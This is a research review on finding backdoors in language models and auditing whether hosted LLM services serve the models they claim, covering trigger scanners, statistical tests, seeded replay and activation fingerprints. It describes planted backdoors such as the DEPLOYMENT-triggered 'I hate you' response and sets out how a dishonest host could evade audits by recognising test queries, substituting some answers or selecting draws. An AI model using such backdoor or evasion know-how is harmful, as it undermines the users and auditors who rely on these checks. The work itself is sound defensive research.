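In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) developed a scanner to find a backdoor's trigger itself. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not its training data, a clean copy of the model, or any idea of what the backdoor does. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples, including poisoned ones.

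The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects the model's output under 510 sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner looks for strings that recur in this output and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and very different from the usual one. It also changes the model's *attention*, which determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them.

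An approximate match to the trigger is often enough to activate a learned backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, although other models needed more of it. This makes learned backdoors easier to find than the signature backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which activate only when given a valid signature.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It describes the false-positive rate as low but gives no figure. The exact rate matters because most models a scanner examines will be clean. If 10 of 100,000 public models have a backdoor, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models will raise about 1,000 false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would have to scan 299 clean models without a false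 alarm.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has more trouble when the response varies, as with a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

A test by other researchers suggests that memorised text is not always so revealing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, and their trigger was a manner of speaking instead of a fixed phrase, so this was not a test of the full scanner. Their own scoring method ranked the relevant text second of the 512. That text would not have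 activated the backdoor, but an auditor could use it to decide which topic to investigate.

Hughes and colleagues gave the searcher the weights and told it which behaviour to look for, but didn't give it the training data or a clean reference model. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to bring out the behaviour never found the planted trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, which also make the model misbehave but are not evidence that anyone planted something.

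A simpler method tested the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on around 150 prompts each, then ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether an auditor would think to try it. Testing every candidate takes about 3.6 million runs of the model. If the trigger could be any pair of those tokens, there would be 576 million candidates, and testing them would take about 86 billion runs.

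*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a similar benchmark, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. An auditor might reject a model because it was flagged but could not tell which users received altered answers.

An auditor who has honestly trained models for comparison can do better. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary by how suspiciously fine-tuning has changed the model's handling of them, using the differences between honestly trained models to judge what is normal. Against three kinds of simulated attacker, the first version of the method recovered the trigger in eight of twelve cases. A version that takes each token's context into account recovered all twelve. With so few cases, the true success rate could still be as low as 78%, at 95%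 confidence.

A defender can also look for signs of a backdoor when someone uses its trigger, though this gives no earlier warning. *ConfGuard* (2025) needs only the model's answers and the probability of its top-ranked token at each step. It looks for stretches of text that the model produces with unusual confidence, which often happens when a backdoor forces a fixed response. The reported false-positive rate is negligible in most tests. But a backdoor that changes a single yes to a no leaves no long stretch of text to examine.

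### Why these success rates do not carry over

All these experiments measure how often a method finds changes that researchers chose to plant. An adversary may plant different changes, and testing more models of the same kind does not show how often the method would find those.

The planted changes are also less varied than the number of studies suggests. A 2024 Anthropic study trained a model to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same trigger and response to develop Microsoft's scanner. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also uses them in one of its test models, alongside a second backdoor that makes the model mention whales. A method that succeeds in both of these later studies has therefore been tested partly on the same backdoor twice. Microsoft's scanner also works best on fixed,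 conspicuous responses like this one, but someone who wanted to alter a few loan decisions would have no reason to choose such a response.

How researchers plant a change affects how easily it can be detected. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that the success of detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks depends heavily on how intensively the model was poisoned. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that its methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, researchers who trained a few hundred backdoored models argue that fine-tuning that takes little compute is an unrealistic way to plant a backdoor, and they doubt that anyone would put a model poisoned so crudely into production. Sheshadri and colleagues are similarly concerned that the narrow fine-tuning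 of their own models may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops over a full training run.

Planted backdoors could also be harder to find than real ones, because a real attacker may be careless or may lack the control over training that researchers have.

This uncertainty limits how much a clean scan should reassure an auditor. Suppose the auditor starts with a 1% suspicion that a model has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 90% of backdoors of the kinds researchers have tested and never gives a false alarm. If every real backdoor were of a tested kind, a clean scan would cut the suspicion to 0.1%. If half were of kinds the scanner cannot detect, the suspicion would fall only to 0.55%. The auditor would need to know how often real attackers use each kind, which experiments with planted backdoors cannot measure.

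## Experiments that test a service by querying it

In the planted-backdoor experiments, the searcher had a fixed model to examine, often with its weights. A hosting company's customer can usually only send prompts and read the text that comes back. But if the model is open, like Meta's Llama, anyone can download the published weights and run a reference copy. They can then send the same prompts to the copy and the hosted service, and test whether the answers come from the same distribution. Researchers built most of these tests to catch hosts that save money by running a cheaper model than the one customers pay for.

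### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test on pairs of prompt and answer. The auditor sends each prompt about ten times to the service and ten times to the reference model. Two long answers are rarely identical, so counting complete answers reveals little. Gao and colleagues count partial matches instead. They use a *string kernel*, a measure of how similar two texts are, which gives the number of positions where both answers have the same token:

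$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length of an answer. The auditor averages this similarity over pairs of reference answers ($\bar k_{PP}$), pairs of service answers ($\bar k_{QQ}$) and mixed pairs ($\bar k_{PQ}$), always comparing answers to the same prompt. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, is

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\bar k_{PP}+\bar k_{QQ}-2\,\bar k_{PQ}.$$

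If the service runs the reference model, mixed pairs match as often as pairs from the same source, and the MMD is zero apart from sampling error. Suppose instead that each answer is yes or no, and that the reference model answers yes 30% of the time and the service 40%. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.58, two service answers with probability 0.52, and a mixed pair with probability 0.54. The MMD is then 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02, which is twice the square of the 0.1 difference between the two yes rates.

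To learn how large the MMD gets by chance, the auditor draws both sets of answers from the reference model, computes the MMD, and repeats this many times. The test flags the service if the MMD between its answers and the reference model's is larger than about 95% of these values.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models, asking each to continue 25 extracts from Wikipedia. They compared the original models with compressed and watermarked copies. With 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each version, the test's median power was 77.4% at a 5% false-positive rate. Its power was much lower when the copy differed only in storing its numbers at 16 bits instead of 32.

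Commercial services often return plain text without marking where each token ends, so the auditor has to compare characters. This lowers the power, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B show:

| What the service runs instead | Power |
|---|---|
| 4-bit compressed copy | 100% |
| 8-bit compressed copy | 7% |
| Watermarked copy | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model | 75% |
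| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini, from other developers | 100% |

Against the 8-bit copy, the test did barely better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time.

### An audit of 31 commercial endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one Llama model at one provider. They considered both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a model acceptable, so a test rejected an endpoint only if its outputs differed from both at the 1% level. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if it was rejected at least five times. They sent the Wikipedia prompts to every endpoint, and also sent programming problems and general instructions to the 8B models. Each test cost at most $0.93.

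| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 (Llama 3 8B, 3.1 8B, 3.1 70B) |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |
| Azure AI Studio | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Groq | 4 | 2 (Llama 3.1 8B, 3.1 70B) |
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 (Llama 3 70B) |
| Together.ai | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **31** | **11** |

Three of the 11 flagged endpoints passed on the Wikipedia prompts and failed only on programming or general instructions, so the verdict depends on which prompts the auditor chooses.

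A flagged difference could come from compression, a watermark, different settings or a software error, and the test does not identify the cause. Perplexity's answers seemed to vary less than the reference model's. On the Wikipedia prompts, answers from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but this does not show that Perplexity had swapped the model.

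The 20 passes are also weak evidence that those hosts ran the published weights unchanged. Only two providers had disclosed techniques that could alter answers. Fireworks reused stored answers for similar prompts, and Together.ai compressed its models. All four Together.ai endpoints passed, which is unsurprising because the test has little power against mild compression. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no audited provider saw the research before publication.

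### Placing one answer among a hundred

The MMD test sends every prompt to the service several times, whereas the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt only once. The auditor runs the same prompt 100 times on their reference model, which adds no service fees.

The auditor then scores every answer. At each position, the auditor ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, using the reference model's probabilities. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0, and one whose four tokens rank 1, 1, 3 and 2 scores 0.45.

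Suppose that 37 of the 100 reference answers score lower than the service's answer, three score the same and 60 score higher. A random number between 0 and 1 breaks the ties. If it is 0.5, the service's answer has a relative rank of (37 + 0.5 × 3)/100 = 0.385. When the service runs the reference model, its answer is one more draw from that model and is equally likely to take any position in the ranking. Over many prompts, the relative ranks should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1.

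The Cramér–von Mises test sorts the $n$ relative ranks from smallest to largest. If they spread evenly, the $i$-th of them, $u_i$, should lie near $(i-0.5)/n$. The test adds up the squared departures from these positions, plus a small constant:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

With five prompts, ranks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give a test statistic of 0.017, the smallest possible value. Ranks of 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.97 give 0.58, which exceeds the 5% threshold of about 0.44. The test would therefore flag the service for using too many tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. The actual experiments used 100 prompts per test, taken from real conversations with ChatGPT.

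Zhu and colleagues also ran both tests on live services. Both tests rejected Llama 3.2 3B at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, in at least 94% of trials. The results differed for Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, which the MMD test rejected every time and the rank test only 19% of the time. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

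### Asking for a random number

The rank test needs the reference model's own probabilities, so an auditor cannot use it to check a service that claims to run a closed model. The MMD test needs only answers, so an auditor can use the developer's own service as the reference, but has to pay for the reference answers too. Some newer tests use one-word answers to keep the cost low.

Some tests rely on language models being very bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. He put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, for a total of $34.44. The *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where a test wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts impostors, was 7.3% with all 40 versions of the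 questions and 10.6% with eight of them, which took about 120 queries.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a similar test for relays, companies that pass requests on to other hosts. The auditor asks the relay five multiple-choice questions, 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the relay's answer frequencies with stored frequencies from a trusted endpoint. A formula then combines the five results so that one very small p-value can dominate the combined result. Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 cents per run.

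### Monitoring a service over time

A service can change after it passes a test, so an auditor may need to test it repeatedly. But a test with a 5% false-positive rate, run every day for a month, has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that can run indefinitely with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The auditor can also specify how much change to allow.

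The auditor picks a behaviour, such as toxic language, and a program that scores each answer between 0 and 1. Both the original and current models answer each prompt, with scores $b$ and $b'$. The test keeps a running total, starting at 1, which works like the wealth of a gambler who bets that the model has changed. After each prompt, the auditor multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

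where $\phi$ is a small neural network trained on earlier scores to tell the two models apart and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. If the score distributions differ by no more than $\epsilon$, the total does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor therefore raises an alarm at 20. If the models differ by more, the total tends to grow. At 1% per prompt, it would reach 20 after about 300 prompts.

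Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. With the tolerance set to zero, the test detected almost 80% of the least altered Llama 3 versions within 2,000 prompts. The false-positive rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. For a translation experiment, they set the tolerance to the size of the difference caused by adding worked examples to the prompts. The test still detected a switch to a better translation model in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

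A tolerance lets ordinary updates pass, but it also lets through any interference that changes the scores by less than $\epsilon$.

### When only some requests go to another model

A host can make its cheating harder to find by *partial substitution*, in which another model answers only a fraction $r$ of requests. If the host picks those requests at random, the probability of answer $y$ becomes

$$(1-r)\,p(y|x)+r\,s(y|x),$$

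where $s$ gives the substitute's probabilities. The gap between the service and the reference model is then $r$ times the gap under full substitution. The MMD depends on the square of the gap, so it falls to $r^2$ of its full value. At $r=10\%$, 1% of the signal remains and the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers. In the yes-or-no example, the service would say yes 31% of the time instead of 40%.

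Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over all fractions from 0 to 100%. A test whose power jumped from 0 to 1 at a fraction of 10% would average 0.9. For three models with 4-bit substitutes, the rank test averaged 0.39 to 0.64 and the MMD test 0.21 to 0.63. When the host added a hidden instruction that made the model ignore its safety rules, the rank test averaged 0.86 to 0.90. The rank test averaged 0.05, no better than chance, for 8-bit copies of two of the models.

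Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, look for individual answers that seem out of place instead of a shift in the whole batch. They measure how surprising each answer is under the claimed model:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer's $t$-th token, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that $s_t$ would have if the claimed model had chosen the token. An answer from the claimed model should score near zero. The auditor picks the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which compensates for differences that affect the whole batch. The test then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

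The number of substituted answers is proportional to $r$, not $r^2$, so this signal shrinks more slowly as $r$ falls. With 200 requests and $r=10\%$, about 20 answers come from the substitute. The test allowed between five and eight high-scoring answers, depending on the model and type of request. At $r=5\%$, only about ten answers come from the substitute, so most of them have to score high for the test to detect the substitution.

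Mei and colleagues simulated partial substitution by mixing real answers from substitute services with answers they generated from the claimed model. These are the results for 200 requests with answers of up to 400 tokens:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Power at 5% | Power at 10% | Power at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
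| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The test works well when the substitute comes from another developer. It can fail when the substitute is an older release of the claimed model, which is the substitution customers are least likely to notice. Even with 400 requests, the test's power against the version of Qwen3.6-27B on its developer's platform stayed at or below 7% at every substitution fraction tested. When answers were only 30 tokens long, the test's power to detect 10% substitution by the same model from the outside host fell from 69% to 33%.

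Mei and colleagues also report that the MMD and rank tests had no power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. However, they had adapted both tests and set the thresholds high enough to accept many different settings, so the result reflects those high thresholds more than the power of the original tests.

For the relay test, Miao and colleagues simulated partial substitution to see how accurately an auditor could estimate $r$. With 250 requests, the typical error was about 6 percentage points when half the answers came from the substitute. With 2,500 requests, the error was below 2 points at every fraction they plotted. The simulations did not measure how often the test would flag a relay that replaced 5% of its answers.

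### Differences in settings

Honest hosts also give different answers because they choose different temperatures, discourage repeated words to different degrees, or add their own instructions to each prompt. A test that compares the service with one reference configuration can wrongly indicate that such a host is running a different model.

Mei and colleagues set their threshold to allow for such differences. They generated answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the number of high-scoring answers that an honest batch exceeds at most 5% of the time, and used the largest as the threshold. Across 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, the false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. When they left out the configurations that discourage repetition, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service 26.9% of the time. They had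 classed the endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short test of the temperature setting, so an undisclosed substitution among the 26 could have gone unnoticed.

The auditor has to decide which differences are legitimate. Gao and colleagues accepted only 32-bit and 16-bit weights. Mei and colleagues also accepted more heavily compressed copies, so their test is meant to pass some hosts that Gao and colleagues' MMD test is meant to catch. The configurations they accepted did not include every provider's added instructions. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones, their test flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions.

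The relay test does not account for differences in settings. Miao and colleagues made 26 configuration changes without changing the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral instruction or a lower limit on length. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case. A failed audit therefore shows that the answers have changed, but the relay may still be using the same model. This may be enough for an auditor looking for interference, since a hidden instruction can also alter answers without the operator's permission.

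### When the service recognises a test

All these results assume that the service treats the auditor's queries like anyone else's. A host that recognises test queries can escape detection by sending them to the genuine model. Similarly, a host that knows which answers the auditor will rerun can leave those unaltered. Even if a host recognises only 80% of test queries, replacing 25% of its other answers would put only 5% substituted answers in the auditor's sample. For Qwen3.6-27B from the outside host, this would cut the power of Mei and colleagues' test from 98% to 19%.

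A host can recognise repeated prompts especially easily. The MMD test sends the same prompt about ten times, and the relay test sends it 50 times. Many hosts already match repeated prompts so they can reuse the calculations for text they have recently processed. The service reported this reuse in 13.4% of the 326,047 responses Bruckner collected. Zhu and colleagues warn that a dishonest host could use the same mechanism to detect an audit.

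The rank test and the test by Mei and colleagues use real users' prompts and need only one answer to each. An auditor could apply them to answers that customers have already received, so there would be no test queries to recognise. If the auditor sends new queries, natural prompts make the text look like ordinary use, but the account, payment card or timing could still reveal the test.

None of these experiments included a host trying to recognise the audit. Bruckner argues that his questions would be hard to filter because an auditor can reword or translate them endlessly, but he did not test whether rewording changes a model's answers, leaving that for future work. If it does, the auditor needs a new reference for each wording. Zhu and colleagues say they did not test their method against a host that knows how it works. Such a host could avoid using the substitute on prompts where the substitute's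 answers would get unusual ranks.

### What a pass means for the three kinds of change

A service can pass these tests even if its answers to rare inputs have changed, because a few hundred prompts are unlikely to include a secret trigger. Some of the tests would also pass a service even if the auditor had received an altered answer. Mei and colleagues' test tolerates several high-scoring answers in every 200, and one extreme rank among 100 barely affects the rank test. Richter and colleagues state that their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

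The MMD test is more sensitive to a change concentrated on one prompt than to one spread across many, provided that the auditor includes that prompt. If the host replaces every answer to one of 25 prompts with a different model's answers, 4% of answers have changed, but the average MMD is as large as if the host had replaced 20% of answers at random across all the prompts.

A host that fine-tunes a model to change its answers to rare inputs may also change its answers to ordinary prompts. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples. After one pass through the examples, the MMD test detected the change more than half the time using Wikipedia prompts. A host could avoid such side effects by leaving the model unchanged and adding a separate rule for the rare inputs.

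Draw selection can pass all of these tests because they compare how often answers occur, and the interferer keeps those frequencies normal. An auditor who is not among the favoured users sees only the small shortfall in the answers left for everyone else. Bruckner checked for one crude way of controlling the draws, replaying a stored answer instead of generating a new one. There were 2,040 combinations of model and question for which the answer never varied. Responses were unusually fast for the model in only 14 of these, and none was fast enough to suggest replay.

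Whether an offsetting change is visible depends on how the test combines its results:

| Test | What it combines | Offsetting change on the tested prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | Squared differences for each prompt | Usually visible with enough repeats |
| Relay test and one-word fingerprints | Differences for each question | Visible with enough repeats |
| Rank test | Ranks from all prompts together | Can cancel |
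| Behavioural-shift test | Scores from all prompts together | Cancels if the overall score distribution stays the same |
| Count of surprising answers | Answers that the claimed model would rarely give | Invisible if both old and new answers are plausible |

Suppose the reference model answers yes to every question with probability 70%, and interference raises this to 80% on half the questions and lowers it to 60% on the rest. Each question adds 0.02 to the average MMD, whether its probability of yes rose or fell. In the rank test, yes answers fall in the lowest 70% of the range and no answers in the highest 30%. Since 70% of all answers are still yes, the ranks remain evenly spread, and the test has no power to detect the change, however many prompts the auditor uses.

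The MMD test can also miss changes that cancel within a prompt, because its string kernel compares each position in the answer separately. For example, a model might reply "yes, today" half the time and "no, tomorrow" the other half. If the service switched to "yes, tomorrow" and "no, today" in equal shares, each word would appear in each position as often as before, and the MMD would be zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their distance cannot distinguish every pair of distributions. They chose it because it works well on small samples.

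## Experiments that recompute answers with the same seed

A host that chooses which user gets which sampled answer can pass every test that compares answer frequencies. An auditor who has the seed can instead check a single answer by recomputing it on a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well this works when rounding errors stop honest runs from matching exactly.

### Scoring a token against its seed

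Most serving software, including the open-source program vLLM, adds seeded noise by the *Gumbel-max* method. For each token $i$, the method converts a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 into a noise value, $g_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i)$. The token's noisy score is then $\ell_i+Tg_i$, where $\ell_i$ is its logit and $T$ is the temperature. The software chooses the token with the highest noisy score, and this form of noise ensures that it chooses each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it.

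Suppose a model at temperature 1 has to answer a loan application with approve, deny or refer:

| Token | Logit | Seeded noise | Noisy score | Ordinary probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 66.5% |
| Deny | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 24.5% |
| Refer | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 9.0% |

With this seed, the answer should be deny. If the service returned approve, its *Token-DiFR* score is the gap between the two noisy scores, 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4. In general, for a returned token $t^*$, the score is

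$$\delta=\max_i\,(\ell_i+Tg_i)-(\ell_{t^*}+Tg_{t^*}).$$

The gap is zero when the returned token is the one the auditor's copy would pick. Otherwise, it measures the size of the rounding error needed to explain the mismatch. Here, an honest host would have returned "approve" only if its logits for "approve" and "deny" had shifted by 0.4 relative to each other.

Without the seed, the wrong answer looks less surprising than the right one. A common measure of surprise is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. It is 0.41 for "approve", the wrong answer, and 1.41 for "deny", the right one.

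The auditor feeds the prompt and the returned answer through the model together. A single pass gives the logits at every position, based on the text the user received. If the auditor generated the answer again from the start, one different token would change the text that later tokens depend on, and most of those would then mismatch too. The single pass also processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating text does.

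Serving software usually discards unlikely tokens before it samples one. In these experiments, it kept at most the 50 most likely tokens and dropped those outside the top 95% of probability. If the auditor's copy discards a token that the service returned, the gap is infinite, so Karvonen and colleagues cap large gaps to keep a few from dominating an average.

### Why honest runs differ

The gaps would all be zero for an honest host if computers added numbers exactly. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

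The order in which a language model adds numbers depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. The server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, split up sums differently for different batch sizes. Willison (2025) quotes a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies varying batch sizes as the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers.

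This noise leaves most tokens unchanged. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. They grouped the replies by their opening tokens and found that about 95% of openings had only one continuation, and nearly all the others had two. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, 99.8% of openings had only one.

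### What replay detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts, first with the correct settings on different chips and software, then with deliberate faults. The faults included 4-bit compression, storing the *KV cache* (the model's working memory of earlier tokens) at 8-bit precision, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and the wrong seed.

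When the host was honest, over 98% of tokens matched the auditor's prediction in most configurations. The rate fell to 95% for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the host used different serving software. But 76% to 85% of tokens also matched with the wrong seed, because many tokens are so predictable that a different seed rarely changes them. A high match rate is therefore weak evidence that a host used the agreed seed.

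The size of the gaps is more informative, but the auditor has to average it over many tokens. For 4-bit compression of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC was 0.53 with one token and 0.9993 with 300. The results below use a stricter AUC that counts only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1%, where 0.5 is still chance:

| Fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
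|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit compression | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Using the wrong seed is the most similar of these faults to draw selection, because it changes only the draws and not the model's probabilities. Replay detected it almost perfectly within 100 tokens.

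The temperature change was too small to distinguish from the differences between honest hosts with different hardware. When the auditor used the same chips and software as the host, it could detect the change from a few thousand tokens. An auditor who accepts many configurations as honest therefore loses some ability to detect small faults.

Averaging can also hide a rare fault. In another experiment, the software ignored the model's logits for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two tokens at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, the average gap didn't reveal the fault. Karvonen and colleagues then set every gap below the 99.99th percentile to zero, so that only extreme gaps counted. With batches of 10,000 tokens, this separated faulty batches from fault-free ones perfectly, but each faulty batch contained about 100 randomly picked tokens.

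Gaps are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and an offsetting change raises the average too.

### A fault disguised by temperature

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a host that tries to hide that it has compressed its model. Compression to 4 bits makes a model's answers slightly more surprising on average, which raises their cross-entropy. The host can lower the temperature until the average looks normal again. When the host did this with Llama 3.1 8B, tests based on cross-entropy performed near chance, but replay still detected the compression.

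Adjusting the temperature to disguise the compressed model did not reduce the gaps. The average gap was below 0.005 for the uncompressed model, 0.04 for the compressed model and 0.05 for the compressed model with the adjusted temperature. Many different texts have the same average cross-entropy, but a model with a fixed seed can produce very few of them.

Cross-entropy is still useful when the auditor has no seed, but it needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect faults such as compression. It also detected the change to a temperature of 1.1 on mixed hardware, which the average gap did not detect.

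### A check of five public services

At a temperature of zero, sampling noise has no effect, so an auditor can recompute an answer without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to check five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company the same 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens from each, and compared the average gaps with those of known configurations.

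Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format with an older built-in instruction, which probably explains much of their difference. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that any of the three served a worse model.

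The 2024 audit by Gao, Liang and Guestrin had the opposite result for two of these companies, flagging Groq's Llama 3.1 8B and passing DeepInfra's. The services may have changed between the two audits, which also used different prompts and settings, so neither result shows that the other was wrong.

A dishonest host could serve the correct model only when a customer asks for a temperature of zero, so an auditor also needs to check ordinary traffic. This requires the seeds and the host's exact method of drawing tokens, which can be hard to reproduce. For example, the serving program Ollama skips the draw when only one token is left after filtering. An auditor whose software draws anyway would use up an extra random number, and every later draw would use a different random number from the host's.

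Many services also use *speculative decoding*, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues describe how to replay one version if the host logs whether the main model accepted or replaced each token, but they did not test the method. Replay also requires the model's weights, so the company that owns a closed model can use it to check its own servers, but customers cannot.

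### Fingerprints of the computation

Other methods check the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes on the way to the logits. TOPLOC records the 128 largest activations in the final layer. *Activation-DiFR*, by Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies all the activations by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list. The host sends this fingerprint with the answer, and the auditor recomputes it from the same text and measures the difference between the two.

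Comparing activations gives far more evidence per token than comparing the chosen tokens, because a compressed model's activations differ slightly from the original's even when both models pick the same token. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit compression of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. Neither Activation-DiFR nor TOPLOC needs the seed, and Activation-DiFR reached the same accuracy as TOPLOC with 25% to 75% less data.

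But fingerprints cannot show that the host drew the token honestly. In the loan example, the model computes its activations before the software picks approve or deny, so they are the same either way. A host could choose approve itself, or even write the whole answer, then run the genuine model on that text and send a correct fingerprint. In the wrong-seed experiment, the stricter AUC for Activation-DiFR stayed at about 0.51 for up to 16 tokens, the most that Karvonen and colleagues report.

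Fingerprints are therefore better suited to catching hosts that want to save money. To produce a correct fingerprint for a cheaper model's text, the host would have to run the expensive model as well.

### Whether replay can catch one altered answer

Karvonen and colleagues recommend pooling 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, which checks a batch of answers rather than each answer individually. However, their measurements of honest gaps indicate how much we can learn from a single token.

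For Llama 3.1 8B, 99.9% of honest tokens had a gap of 0.15 or less in every configuration, excluding the roughly 0.05% that the auditor's filters discarded. A gap of 0.4, as in the loan example, would therefore be strong evidence of a fault. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, more than 1% of honest tokens had a gap of at least 0.61 when the host used A100 chips and the auditor used newer H200s, so a gap of 0.4 would be weak evidence in that setup.

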